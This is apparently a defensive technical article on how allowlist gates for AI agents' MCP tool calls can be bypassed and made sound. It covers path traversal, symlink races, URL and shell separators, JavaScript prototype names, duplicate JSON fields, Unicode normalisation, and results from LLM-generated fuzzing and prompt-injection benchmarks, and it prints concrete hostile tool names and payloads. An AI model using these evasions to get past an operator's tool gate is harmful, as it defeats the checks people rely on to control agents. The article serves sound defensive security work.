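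The order of the steps matters too. PraisonAI, another agent framework, simplified the path before searching it for `..`, as OSV's *GHSA-693f-pf34-72c5* shows. This turned `/tmp/../etc/passwd` into `/etc/passwd`, so the search found nothing. The advisory's sample code describes the test as always false, which is slightly too strong, since Python keeps a `..` at the start of a relative path. An attacker could also have asked for `/etc/passwd` directly, so the code needed to compare the simplified path with a permitted folder.

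The last row of the table shows a limit of the correct check: it keeps the dispatcher inside `/srv/tools` but does not restrict which of the tools there the model may use. `./delete_file` stays inside the folder, so the check rightly accepts it, but the name does not match a denylist entry for `delete_file`.

### Links that change after the check

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder. If `/srv/tools/report` is a link to `/srv/admin/wipe`, its path looks harmless, and only a check that follows the link can block it. The MCP Filesystem server had a second flaw of this kind. According to Cymulate, faulty error handling caused the server to check the folder that contained the link instead of the link's target.

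Even a check that follows links can be out of date by the time the file is read. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked agents to read a report through a link that first pointed to a permitted file. After the check and before the read, they pointed the link at a private file. The agents read the private file in all four frameworks tested: LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw.

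In another of their experiments, Lazer and colleagues put `../../private/customer_credentials.txt` into a list of attachments, and all four protected setups kept the agent away from the file. Three resolved and checked the path, and OpenClaw used its sandbox. Lazer and colleagues point out that these setups included checks written for the application, so the result does not show that the frameworks are safe by default. Both experiments concerned file paths and used a single small model, gpt-4o-mini.

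Developers disagree about how to close the gap between checking a path and using it. OpenClaw's installer for downloaded skills checked the text of a folder's path and then used that path again while copying files, so someone with access to the machine could redirect it in between. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vhwf-4x96-vqx2* (2026), OpenClaw now resolves the folder immediately after the check and derives all later paths from the result. The skillctl developers decided against resolving paths. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49599 · Crates.Io · Skillctl* describes their fix as checking the components of the path's text and checking for links when copying. The text check cannot go out of date because it depends only on the string, but the link check still leaves a short gap unless the program checks and opens the file in one operation.

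On Linux, a program can open the base folder once and then use the system call `openat2` with the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which refuses any path that leads out of the folder. Hard links need separate treatment, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and has no target to follow. For a folder of tools, the simplest protection is to stop the agent and its tools from writing there.

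### Names in web addresses

Some servers give each tool its own web address, called a route. An MCP server normally receives the tool's name inside a message, but the code behind it may pass the call to an older web service with addresses such as `/run/read_file`. If that code appends the name to `/run/` unchanged, the name can alter the rest of the address. Every name in the next table differs from `delete_file`, so a denylist containing only `delete_file` lets them all through.

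| Name | How later software reads it | Route reached |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_file?x` | The question mark ends the path and starts a query | `/run/delete_file` |
| `delete_file#x` | The client drops everything from the # onward | `/run/delete_file` |
| `%64elete_file` | The server decodes `%64` as the letter d | `/run/delete_file` |
| `../admin/wipe` | The client or server goes up one level | `/admin/wipe` |
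| `..%2Fadmin%2Fwipe` | The server may decode `%2F` as a slash before it picks a route | `/admin/wipe` on some servers |

The codes `%2F` and `%64` come from percent-encoding, which writes a character as a percent sign and its byte in hexadecimal. A dispatcher should percent-encode the whole name before adding it to the address. The question mark then becomes `%3F`, the slash `%2F` and the percent sign `%25`, and the server decodes them to recover the original name as one piece. In JavaScript, `encodeURIComponent` does this. Python's `quote` doesn't encode slashes unless the programmer adds `safe=""`. Neither function changes dots, so the dispatcher must also refuse the names `.` and `..`. Encoding also fails if a proxy decodes the address once and the server decodes it again.

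No advisory found from 2025 or 2026 describes such an attack on a tool name. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* comes closest. Links that begin with `cursor://` tell the editor what to do, and the `mcp/install` address takes a server name and an encoded configuration. The danger Adversa AI describes comes mainly from the configuration, which contains a command to run, rather than the name.

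### Names in command lines

A command shell reads a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. One of the names that Metere used to test his gate, `list_labels; delete_everything`, relies on this. A dispatcher that builds a shell command from the name would produce

```
/srv/tools/list_labels; delete_everything
```

and the shell would run the permitted tool and then look for a command called `delete_everything`. The characters `&`, `|` and a line break can also separate commands. The attack needs a careless gate as well as a shell, for example a gate that tests only whether the name begins with a permitted one.

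The dispatcher can avoid the shell by passing the program's path and arguments to the operating system separately. The operating system then looks for a single file whose name contains a semicolon, and normally finds none. This does not stop `../admin/wipe`, which is a valid path even without a shell.

A program can also mistake a name for an option, because many programs treat a word that starts with a hyphen as a setting. GitLab's *GHSA-74p7-6h78-gw8p* (2026) describes a critical flaw of this kind in skillctl, which took an identifier called `source_sha` from a project's configuration file and passed it to the version-control program git. An attacker could set it to `--name-only`, which git would treat as an option. The identifier should have been a hexadecimal hash, so a check that allowed only hexadecimal digits would have rejected the hyphen.

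### Spaces, line breaks and null characters

The dispatcher in an earlier example removed a space from the end of `delete_file` before looking it up. On Windows, the same thing can happen even if the dispatcher doesn't trim names, because the usual file functions ignore spaces and dots at the end of a name. If the server stores one file per tool, a request for `delete_file.` opens `delete_file`. In a shell command, a space separates the program from its arguments, so `delete_file notes.txt` runs `delete_file` on `notes.txt`.

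A name that ends in a line break can get past a pattern that looks strict. In Python, the dollar sign in `^[a-z_]+$` matches at the end of the string, but also just before a final line break. The pattern therefore accepts `delete_file` followed by a line break, and a denylist containing `delete_file` would miss it too. If the dispatcher then removes the line break, the tool runs. Python's `fullmatch` function rejects the name. Attackers can also use line breaks to forge log entries, because the text after the break appears as a new line. In an HTTP header, a line break could start a new header, though most client software now refuses it.

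The programming language C uses the null character, U+0000, to mark the end of a string, but JSON can carry it within a string as `\u0000`. Suppose a gate written in Python receives `delete_file\u0000x` and compares all thirteen characters with its denylist. It finds no match and allows the call, but a dispatcher written in C may stop reading at the null and run `delete_file`. The null can also cut off an ending that the dispatcher adds, such as `.json`. Python and Node.js now refuse to open a file whose path contains a null, so the risk is mostly in older software and in components written in C.

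### Keeping the name out of the path

A host or server can refuse any name that contains a slash, backslash, percent sign, space or control character. Listing the allowed characters is safer, because no one has to remember every dangerous one. A rule that allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, with no hyphen at the start, would block every name in this section. It may also block legitimate tools, since the first proposal for MCP tool names allowed slashes. And if the dispatcher still uses the name to build a file path, it can run any file in the folder that has an ordinary name, such as a forgotten test script.

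Looking the name up in a table avoids this:

```python
TOOLS = {
    "read_file":   "/srv/tools/read_file",
    "list_labels": "/srv/tools/list_labels",
}
path = TOOLS.get(name)
```

A lookup table is the better choice when the operator knows the tools in advance. The operator writes the paths, and the model's text only selects one of them. A name that isn't in the table selects nothing, whatever characters it contains. In JavaScript, a `Map` is safer than an ordinary object, which has built-in entries under names such as `constructor`.

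A host that caches tool descriptions from unfamiliar servers can choose the file names itself, even though the tool names aren't known in advance. For example, it could store the first tool's description in `0001.json` and keep the tool's real name inside the file.

An exact-match allowlist also stops these names if it runs before the dispatcher. Metere had a language model write names to attack his gate. The distinct names included 752 with path traversal, 3,469 with separators or chained commands, and 9,012 with whitespace or control characters, and the gate refused all of them. He tested only the gate, so the results don't show how many of the names would have worked against a carelessly written dispatcher.

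### Traversal in an argument

Among recent advisories for agent software, path traversal turns up more often in a tool's arguments than in a name. SecureLayer7's *faf-mcp Arbitrary File Read/Write via Unconfined Path Argument* gives an example from an MCP server:

```json
{ "name": "faf_write",
  "arguments": { "path": "../../../tmp/pwned",
                 "content": "attacker-controlled content" } }
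```

The name `faf_write` is ordinary, so if the operator has put it on the allowlist, the gate correctly admits the call. A second call in the same demonstration reads a private key by giving `faf_read` the path `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which has no `..` for a filter to catch. The server did not confine the resolved path to a folder, so it could reach any file that its account on the machine had permission to access.

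VulnCheck's *Agno PythonTools path traversal via joinpath file_name argument* describes a similar flaw in the agent framework Agno. An attacker could use it to read, write or run files outside the intended folder, including through prompt injection. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55557* reported another in browse-mcp, a server that controls a web browser. A web page could get the agent to save a download over `~/.bashrc`, a file whose commands run when the user opens a terminal.

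It would be hard to catch all three at a gateway, because the dangerous value is in a different argument each time (`path`, `file_name` and `save_dir`). The best place for the check is the tool itself, where it is already clear which argument is a path and which folder it should stay in.

An unsafe argument to a permitted tool can also defeat the check on names. If the tool can write to `/srv/tools`, an attacker can use it to replace the program stored there as `read_file`. The next call to `read_file` matches the allowlist exactly and runs the attacker's code.

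## Why exact-match allowlists hold, and what tests of them show

An exact-match allowlist admits a tool name only if it equals an entry character for character. Even when this check works perfectly, the wrong code runs if an attacker has replaced the program stored as `read_file`. The allowlist therefore protects an operator only under certain conditions, which a short proof identifies.

### The proof

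Let A be the allowlist. Let g(n) be true when the gate admits the string n, and let r(n) be the tool that the dispatcher looks up and runs for n, or nothing if no tool matches. An attack is a string n for which g(n) is true and r(n) is a tool the operator has not authorised.

Two premises are enough to rule out attacks:

- g(n) is true only if n is in A.
- For every name in A, r gives the tool that the operator intended.

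Suppose some string n were an attack. The gate admits n, so n is in A. The dispatcher then runs the tool the operator intended for that name, which is authorised. This contradicts the definition of an attack, so no such string exists.

The proof does not depend on how inventive the attacker is or on which characters Unicode contains. The operator only has to check that the dispatcher handles the entries in A correctly, which means two lookups in the running example. The dispatcher could trim spaces, ignore capitalization or treat names as file paths, and this would matter only if it changed which tool `read_file` or `list_labels` resolves to.

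A gate that refuses every call also satisfies the first premise, so the proof establishes safety but not usefulness. A test of a real gate should therefore confirm that it accepts the permitted names.

A denylist depends much more on the dispatcher. It is safe only if it contains every string that r maps to an unauthorised tool. That is possible if the dispatcher compares names exactly and the server's tools never change. In the running example, a denylist containing only `delete_file` would then be as safe as the allowlist. But if the dispatcher strips trailing spaces, the denylist also needs `delete_file` followed by one space, two spaces, and so on without limit. And if the server adds a tool called `purge_mailbox`, the denylist lets it through until somebody notices, whereas the allowlist refuses it until somebody approves it.

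### Strings that nobody reviewed

Several common checks look like allowlists but accept names that aren't on the list. The table compares them with an exact-match allowlist and a denylist.

| Rule for admitting a name | Strings admitted | An unreviewed example |
|---|---|---|
| Equals `read_file` or `list_labels` | 2 | None |
| Equals one of them, ignoring ASCII capitals | 1,280 | `Read_File` |
| Matches the wildcard `read_*` or `list_*` | No limit | `read_and_delete` |
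| Contains `read_file` or `list_labels` | No limit | `list_labels; delete_file` |
| Differs from `delete_file` | All but one | `purge_mailbox` |

The figure of 1,280 is the total number of ways to capitalize the letters in `read_file` and `list_labels`. `read_file` has eight letters, each of which can be upper or lower case, so it has 2⁸ = 256 spellings. `list_labels` has ten letters, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

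An unreviewed string becomes an attack only if the dispatcher maps it to an unauthorised tool. `Read_File` does nothing if the dispatcher is case-sensitive and no tool has that exact name. But the operator's second premise must now hold for 1,280 strings instead of two, and with a wildcard it must also hold for names that the server's owner has not invented yet.

Wildcards save operators from typing out dozens of names, but an operator who writes `read_*` after reviewing a server's tools also approves any tool added later whose name starts with `read_`. The July 2026 revision of MCP helps a little. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the result of `tools/list` no longer varies between connections. A server that follows the specification therefore shouldn't show the operator and the agent different lists, though it can still change the list later.

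### Four conditions

In a working system, the two premises come down to four conditions:

1. The dispatcher receives the very name that the gate checked.
2. Each listed name resolves to one intended tool on one intended server.
3. Whoever put the name on the list knew what it was.
4. The gate's comparison is true equality.

The first premise follows from true equality, and the second follows from the conditions about servers and the person who wrote the list. The gate must also pass on the same name it checked. This requirement is easy to overlook because the proof uses n for both the string the gate reads and the string the dispatcher reads, which can differ in real software.

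### True equality and the JavaScript object trap

In JavaScript, programmers often use an object as a list, with the permitted names as its keys:

```js
const allowed = { read_file: true, list_labels: true };
if (allowed[name]) admit();
```

This gate accepts `constructor`. A JavaScript object inherits properties from a shared parent, called its prototype, and a lookup in square brackets searches the prototype when the object itself has no such key. `allowed["constructor"]` therefore returns a built-in function, which counts as true. `toString`, `valueOf`, `__proto__` and eight other inherited names also pass, so the gate accepts fourteen names when the operator listed only two.

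An attacker who can only send email gains little from this, because the dispatcher normally has no tool called `constructor`. The operator of a hostile MCP server can do more, because MCP lets a server choose its own tool names. The operator could register a destructive tool as `toString`, and the gate would allow calls to it even though that name isn't on the list.

Any of these lines repairs the check:

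```js
new Set(["read_file", "list_labels"]).has(name)
Object.hasOwn(allowed, name)
allowed[name] === true
```

A `Set` contains only what the programmer puts in it. `Object.hasOwn` tests whether the object itself has the key and ignores the prototype. The third line works because none of the inherited values is exactly `true`, but it stops working if someone later stores something other than `true` in the object. Another option is `Object.create(null)`, which makes an object with no prototype.

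This problem has occurred in a real agent library, Vercel's AI SDK, which developers use to build agents in JavaScript. Socket, a company that analyses software packages, publishes a comparison of versions 7.0.18 and 7.0.19. The older version looked up tools with `tools?.[toolName]`. The newer one replaces this throughout with a function, `getOwn`, that ignores inherited properties. According to comments in the code, tool names can come from the model or from a message history that a client supplies, and names such as `constructor` would get past the checks for unknown tools.

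According to the comments, such a name would have made the library skip input validation in one place without warning. The comments include no case of a forbidden tool actually running. The library also checks that what it found is an executable tool before running it, which probably limited the damage.

Python has a different trap. An operator who wants to permit only a preview tool might write:

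```python
ALLOWED = ("delete_file_preview")
if name in ALLOWED:
    admit()
```

Without a comma after the name, Python treats the value in parentheses as an ordinary string, so `in` tests for a substring. The gate admits `delete_file` because it occurs inside `delete_file_preview`. Writing the value in curly brackets, as a set, avoids the problem. The same mistake can happen when a program reads its list from a setting such as `ALLOWED_TOOLS=read_file,list_labels` without splitting it at the commas.

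Whether two names count as equal can also depend on where the allowlist is stored. MySQL's default text comparison ignores case and accents, so a query for `Read_File` finds the row for `read_file`. Lower-casing or normalising a name before the comparison can also make different names match.

### Passing on the name that the gate checked

A host that checks a name and then writes the outgoing message from the same variable meets this condition easily. This is harder for a gateway between host and server, because the message it receives is already written and may contain the name more than once.

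Over HTTP, the rule that the `Mcp-Name` header must match the body helps to keep the copies consistent. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and the error code -32020:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "error": {
    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Header mismatch: Mcp-Name header value 'read_file' does not match body value 'delete_file'"
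  }
}
```

The next table applies the rule to several requests.

| `Mcp-Name` header | Name in the body | What the server must do |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `delete_file` | Reject |
| Missing | `read_file` | Reject |
| `Read_File` | `read_file` | Reject, since header values are case-sensitive |
| `read_file` with spaces around it | `read_file` | Accept, since HTTP ignores the outer spaces |
| Base64 form of `delete_file` | `delete_file` | Decode, then accept |

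"Accept" means only that the two copies agree. The last request names `delete_file` in both places, but a gate still has to block it.

The rule comes from the proposal SEP-2243. The text on the Model Context Protocol site applies it to the server and to any intermediary that processes the body.

Developers should build from the specification and not from the proposal, because the two differ in places. The project has changed the error code from -32001 to -32020 since it accepted the proposal, as a note on the Model Context Protocol page for SEP-2243 records. A second difference could matter for security. The specification requires the marker `=?base64?`, which introduces an encoded name, to be in lower case. SEP-2243 contains the same rule, but one of the test cases in the Model Context Protocol proposal requires servers to accept the marker in capitals too. Consider this header:

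```http
Mcp-Name: =?BASE64?ZGVsZXRlX2ZpbGU=?=
```

A server that follows the test case decodes the header to `delete_file`, finds the same name in the body and runs the tool. A gateway that follows the specification and reads only headers takes the encoded value as the tool's name. It lets the call through if it uses a denylist, but refuses it if it uses an exact-match allowlist.

#### Two readings of one message body

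Even a gateway that reads the body can end up checking a different name from the one the server uses. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in the official MCP software kit for the programming language Go. Versions before 1.3.1 ignored capitals in the names of JSON fields. An attacker could take advantage of this with a message such as:

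```json
"params": { "name": "read_file", "Name": "delete_file" }
```

A gateway written in Python reads `read_file` from the `name` field and admits the call. The request also has a second field, containing `delete_file`, that the server's Go parser treats as `name`. The parser keeps the last value, so the server runs `delete_file`. The allowlist and the comparison are correct, but the gateway checked a different string from the one the server used. GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 7.0 out of 10.

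According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), the same parser also read two non-ASCII characters as ordinary letters: the long s (ſ, U+017F) as an s and the kelvin sign (U+212A) as a k. A field called `paramſ` would therefore count as `params`. A look-alike character in a field name can mislead a gateway even if the gateway checks every character of the tool name.

To repair this, the developers switched to another parser, but it treated a field name followed by null characters as equal to the plain name. According to Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj*, an attacker could combine this with a duplicate field, because the parser used the last value. In the running example, placing `"name\u0000": "delete_file"` after `"name": "read_file"` would make the parser read the tool name as `delete_file`. Version 1.4.1 fixed this. The MCP kits for TypeScript and Python would have rejected such messages,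 so the flaw mattered most where a Go server ran behind a gateway written in another language.

An attacker who can only send email to the agent cannot use either flaw, because the host's code writes the field names. The attacker has to control the client or a machine on the route.

The header rule now gives some protection against such messages if both sides apply it. If the header contains `read_file`, the Go server rejects the request because it found `delete_file` in the body. If the header contains `delete_file`, the gateway detects a mismatch because it found `read_file` in the body.

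A gateway can also write a new message, containing only the fields it recognizes and the values it has checked, instead of forwarding the original bytes. The server then receives a single `name`, so the gateway doesn't depend on the server's parser. This fails if the gateway copies unknown fields into the new message, because the server would then receive `Name` too.

### One tool on one server

Two servers may each offer a tool called `read_file`. If the allowlist contains only bare names, the gate finds a match in both cases, and the host's routing decides which tool runs. Storing the server together with the name removes the ambiguity:

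```python
ALLOWED = {
    ("https://tools.example/mcp", "read_file"),
    ("https://tools.example/mcp", "list_labels"),
}
if (server_url, name) not in ALLOWED:
    refuse()
send(server_url, name, arguments)
```

The host has to choose the server before the check and send the call to that server afterwards. In the proof, n then stands for the server and tool name together. Rewriting names before the lookup can still cause trouble if it makes two different tool names identical.

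Metere keeps a separate list for each server's address, which has the same effect. He also wants confirmation that the operator approved the server. Web encryption confirms that the host has reached the address it asked for, but anyone can get a valid certificate for an address they control.

His answer is a signed document that a server publishes at a fixed location. The host checks that a trusted key signed it, that the key has not expired, and that the key's owner is allowed to vouch for the level of sensitivity the server claims. It also checks that this level is high enough for the task and that the document is valid for the address in question. Google publishes no such document for Gmail, so the host relies on its own signed registration of Google's address. The stricter of the system's two editions blocks all calls to a server that fails the check, while the open edition returns a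 warning and lets the host continue.

### Knowing what a listed name means

The gate cannot check whether an administrator understood an entry, so approving a look-alike tool by mistake gives it real permission. An entry can also go out of date. Metere describes servers that present a harmless tool when the host connects and later change its parameters or behavior. His allowlist does not detect these changes, which he leaves to separate monitoring software.

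The Vercel release that fixed the object lookup also added two functions that do part of this job. `fingerprintTools` computes a short code, or hash, from each tool's title, description and input format. The application stores the hashes when a person reviews the tools, and `detectToolDrift` later reports which tools have been added, removed or changed. The application has to handle any changes itself. If the server's owner changes only the code behind a tool, its hash stays the same.

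In some systems, software writes the allowlist. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes choosing a new set of tools for each step of a task. A high-risk tool such as `send_email` joins the set only if the task needs it next and the system holds trusted evidence of permission, such as a recipient the user has confirmed. The proof then applies to each step separately, with that step's set of tools as A.

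Iyer and Babu state that this works only if the software blocks every call outside the chosen set. The gate has to refuse a call to `delete_file` even if the name was left out of the text that the model reads, because a hostile email can mention the name and the model can then write it.

They tested the method on their own benchmark with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. It stopped every injected call to the high-risk tools the attacks targeted, as long as the evidence of permission was trustworthy. The defence failed when the injected text could forge that evidence. An attacker who can change the allowlist doesn't need a strange tool name and can request `send_email` directly.

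### What Metere tested

When Metere's gate refuses a call, it records the server's connector and the requested name in a log that reveals later alterations.

He first tested the gate with a fixed set of names. The set contained 31 attempts to get past an allowlist, including names with changed capitals, extra spaces, look-alike characters, path traversal and fragments of JSON, and also `__proto__` and `constructor`. The gate refused all 31 and admitted only the two names that were exactly on the list. (Metere calls the suite hand-written in one place, but elsewhere says that a language model wrote its contents.)

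The tests replaced the network with a stand-in that counted every attempt to send something, and it counted none for the refused calls. This matters because a gate with a badly placed check could record a refusal and send the call anyway.

He then had llama3.2, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, invent names to get past the gate. Over 1,500 rounds, it produced 47,945 names, 27,025 of them distinct. The gate refused every one, and there were again no network writes. The table lists Metere's categories and a programming mistake that each might have exposed.

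| Category | Distinct names, all refused | A mistake they might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified or other | 12,106 | Unclear |
| Whitespace or control characters | 9,012 | The gate trims the name before comparing it |
| Separators or chained commands | 3,469 | The gate checks only how the name begins |
| Near misses, at most two edits away | 1,251 | The gate tests for a substring or accepts close matches |
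| Path traversal | 752 | The gate compares only the last part of a path |
| Homoglyphs, zero-width characters or right-to-left overrides | 393 | The gate removes hidden characters or replaces look-alikes |
| Capitals changed in a permitted name | 42 | The gate ignores capitals |

The largest group is the least informative, because almost any allowlist would reject a name that resembles nothing on it. The Unicode tricks make up about 1.5% of the total. Metere counts three kinds together, so the figures don't show how many of the 393 used, for example, a right-to-left override.

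Metere also tried the gate with Google's live Gmail server, using a local model as the agent. The host sent a permitted call to Google. When the model called a tool outside the list, the host blocked the call before contacting the network. Metere does not report how many such calls he made.

### What the results are worth

A correct exact-match gate refuses any name that differs from every entry on its list. The test counted only such names as evasions, so a correct gate was certain to refuse them all. As Metere also points out, the outcome does not depend on the quality of the model, because a stronger model would only produce more inventive names for the gate to refuse. The principle already holds for every possible string, so the 27,025 names only test whether his code implements it correctly.

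The tests also cannot give a failure rate, because llama3.2's names are not a random sample of what attackers will try, and a gate of this kind gives the same answer to the same string every time. If the 27,025 trials had been random, the lack of failures would put the rate below about 1 in 9,000 with 95% confidence. Metere rightly rejects the idea of a probability, but he overstates the result by calling it "full coverage", because the tests cover only the names that one small model produced.

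The campaign is still useful as a test of code, though most of it is redundant. Its 42 names with changed capitals can expose a gate that ignores capitalization, but one such name would probably have been enough. The fixed set of 31 covers nearly the same mistakes, as well as the JavaScript trap, and runs in seconds without a model.

Tests of this sort can find real errors. While testing the part of the system that checks servers, Metere found that an earlier version accepted a valid signed document from the wrong address, and he fixed the error. That check has many steps, which leaves more room for mistakes than a comparison of two strings.

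Metere's company sells the system, so he has an interest in a clean result, but anyone can rerun the fixed tests, which come with the open edition. The limited range of the tests matters more than any doubt about the numbers. The llama3.2 campaign tested whether the gate compares names correctly and whether the host rejects forged versions of the signed documents that servers publish. The host rejected all 14,378 distinct forgeries. The campaign did not test cases where another component normalises the name, two servers have tools with the same name, or the allowlist contains a dangerous entry.

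### A test that includes the dispatcher

An operator can learn more by sending the names through the whole system and recording which tool runs. In the running example, a test server could offer harmless versions of `read_file`, `list_labels` and `delete_file` that only note that someone called them:

```python
for name in hostile_names:
    ran.clear()
    admitted = call_through_host(name)
    assert not admitted
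    assert ran == []
```

The test checks the gate's decision and the result separately. If the gate admits a bad name but nothing runs, the check on the result passes and the check on the decision fails, which shows that the gate is weak. The operator should also run the two permitted names and confirm that each starts the right tool exactly once.

The test server should also offer a tool called `toString`, to check whether the allowlist lookup wrongly accepts names that JavaScript objects inherit. A second server with its own `read_file` shows whether the host confuses the two tools. If a gateway checks the calls, the test needs raw messages with duplicate fields and mismatched headers, because a correctly built host would never send them.

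A programmer can check the test by breaking the gate on purpose, for example by making it ignore capitalization or remove trailing spaces before the comparison. If the test still passes, the set of hostile names lacks one that would expose the change. A badly chosen allowlist will pass all of these tests, because the expected results come from the same list.

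## How normalising a name can undo the check

Programmers sometimes make a gate ignore case or strip spaces, because people and models do not always write a tool's name exactly as the server registered it. Both are forms of normalisation, which turns several spellings of a string into one. But an exact-match allowlist protects the operator only if the dispatcher receives the name that the gate checked, and a normalising step in the wrong place can give the two components different names.

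### What each operation changes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (UAX #15, 2026) bases its normalisation forms on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings should always look the same, such as é written as one code point or as an e with a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look different. For example, the ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) is a single character, but it is compatibility-equivalent to the two letters f and i.

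To compute the form called NFC, software breaks each character into its canonical parts, sorts the accents into a fixed order and joins the parts again where Unicode has a combined character. NFKC works the same way, except that the first step also breaks up characters such as the ligature. The last step never puts a ligature back together, so ﬁ stays as plain `fi`. (The other two forms, NFD and NFKD, leave out the joining step.)

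Here is the permitted name from the running example, first in ordinary letters and then with the ligature:

```
read_file    9 code points    72 65 61 64 5F 66 69 6C 65
read_ﬁle     8 code points    72 65 61 64 5F EF AC 81 6C 65
```

Programs often clean up names in other ways too. Case folding removes the difference between capital and small letters, trimming removes whitespace at both ends, and some programs delete invisible characters. The table shows what each operation does to eight names.

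| Stored name | NFC | NFKC | Case folding | Trimming | Deleting invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ﬁle` with the ligature | Same | `read_file` | `read_file` | Same | Same |
| `ｒｅａｄ_file` with full-width letters | Same | `read_file` | Same | Same | Same |
| `．．／wipe` with U+FF0E twice and U+FF0F | Same | `../wipe` | Same | Same | Same |
| `Read_File` | Same | Same | `read_file` | Same | Same |
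| `read_file` with a space at the end | Same | Same | Same | `read_file` | Same |
| `read` U+200B `_file` | Same | Same | Same | Same | `read_file` |
| `cafe` U+0301 | `café` with U+00E9 | `café` with U+00E9 | Same | Same | Same |
| `reаd_file` with the Cyrillic U+0430 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The third row shows how NFKC can undo a path-traversal filter. U+FF0E and U+FF0F are the full-width dot and slash, which East Asian text uses to match the width of a Chinese character. A filter that looks for an ordinary dot or slash before normalisation misses them, and NFKC then converts them to the ordinary characters.

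Case folding changes more than lower-casing does. In Python, `lower()` doesn't change the ligature `ﬁ` (U+FB01), but `casefold()` turns it into the two letters `fi`. It also turns ß into ss, so `send_meßage` becomes `send_message`. NFC changes fewer characters than NFKC but can still turn non-ASCII characters into ASCII ones. It turns the kelvin sign (U+212A) into a capital K, and the Greek question mark (U+037E) into a semicolon, which separates commands in a shell.

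None of the operations changes the Cyrillic а, so NFKC does not protect against homoglyphs. Detecting them requires a different Unicode procedure, which computes a form called a skeleton.

All four normalisation forms leave ASCII text unchanged, so if a server's tools all have ASCII names, normalisation can affect only misspelt or hostile requests. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it erases distinctions that may carry meaning. In its FAQ, the Consortium considers NFKC most suitable for restricted kinds of text such as identifiers. A tool name is an identifier, so NFKC is a reasonable choice for it, but the result depends on when a program applies it.

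### Four ways to combine normalising with a check

A programmer who wants both NFKC and an allowlist can combine them in at least four ways:

```python
# Check, then normalise
if name in ALLOWED:
    run(nfkc(name))

# Normalise a copy, check it, forward the original
if nfkc(name) in ALLOWED:
    run(name)

# Normalise, then check and forward the result
clean = nfkc(name)
if clean in ALLOWED:
    run(clean)

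# Refuse any name that normalising would change
if name == nfkc(name) and name in ALLOWED:
    run(name)
```

The next table shows how each design handles `read_ﬁle`, spelled with the ligature. The allowlist contains `read_file` and `list_labels`. In the middle column, someone has also registered a separate, hostile tool under the ligature spelling. In the last column, a denylist containing `delete_file` replaces the allowlist, and the name being checked is `delete_ﬁle`, spelled with the same ligature. The dispatcher looks up exactly the string it receives.

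| Design | Allowlist, call to `read_ﬁle` | The same call, with a hostile `read_ﬁle` registered | Denylist, call to `delete_ﬁle` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then normalise | Refuses | Refuses | Admits, and `delete_file` runs |
| Normalise a copy, forward the original | Admits, but no tool has that name | Admits, and the hostile tool runs | Refuses |
| Normalise, check and forward the result | Admits, and `read_file` runs | Admits, and the genuine `read_file` runs | Refuses |
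| Refuse names that normalising would change | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

#### Checking first

If the denylist check runs before normalisation, it misses `delete_ﬁle`, which becomes the forbidden name only afterwards. MITRE's catalogue of programming weaknesses lists this mistake as *CWE-180*, checking an input before canonicalising it (putting it into a single standard form). The entry's example is a program that accepts any path beginning with `/safe_dir/` and then simplifies it. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes the check and becomes `/`, the top folder of the file system.

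Microsoft's web server IIS had a fault of this kind in 2000. It searched an address for `../` before it had finished decoding the characters. An attacker could write the slash as the bytes C0 AF, an over-long UTF-8 form that decoders must now reject. The search missed these bytes, and IIS then decoded them to a slash and followed the path out of the web folder. Attackers could use this to run programs on the server. Microsoft had to repair IIS again the next year because the server decoded part of an address a second time after the check.

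MITRE recommends decoding and canonicalising input before checking it, and never decoding it twice. It warns that mistakes in these steps can defeat allowlists too. The allowlist in its example is vulnerable because it accepts every path with a certain prefix. An exact-match allowlist is safer because it accepts only the listed names. Normalising a name after the check does no harm if it leaves every listed name unchanged, as NFKC does with `read_file` and `list_labels`.

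Normalising a name after the check can do harm if it changes an allowed name. Suppose a server offers `Archive`, which copies messages to another folder, and `archive`, which also deletes the originals. The operator allows only `Archive`. If the dispatcher lower-cases the name after the check, it runs `archive` and deletes the originals.

#### Forwarding the original

Normalising only a copy of the name can still let an attack through, even when the steps follow the order MITRE advises. The gate finds the normalised copy, `read_file`, on the allowlist, but the dispatcher receives the original `read_ﬁle`, spelled with the ﬁ ligature, and runs the hostile tool. An exact-match allowlist without normalisation would have refused the call.

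The corrected example in MITRE's entry avoids this because it returns the simplified path, the same form that it checked. (It computes that path twice, so a link that changes between the two computations could still cause trouble.)

A dishonest operator whose `read_file` is already on the allowlist gains little from the ligature, since they can put any code behind that name. Someone who runs a second server has more to gain if the host's allowlist records tool names without their servers. The host may refuse to register a second `read_file`, but if it checks only for identical names, it will register `read_ﬁle` as a new tool. The gate will then normalise that name to `read_file` and permit it.

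#### Forwarding the result

Normalising the name first and forwarding the result gives the gate and the dispatcher the same string. This design is sound, but it can break legitimate names that normalising changes. If a server registered `café_search` with the accent as a separate character, the host will request the version with a single-character é and get an "Unknown tool" error. Over HTTP, the gateway also has to change the name in both the header and the body, or the server will reject the request because the two don't match. The gateway's log should keep the original spelling, since a ligature in a tool name may be the only sign of an attempted attack.

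#### Refusing the name

The last design never changes the string, so it checks and sends the same version. With an allowlist of lower-case ASCII names, the extra test doesn't change which calls get through, because no disguised spelling equals an entry. It can still give a more useful error message than "not on the list".

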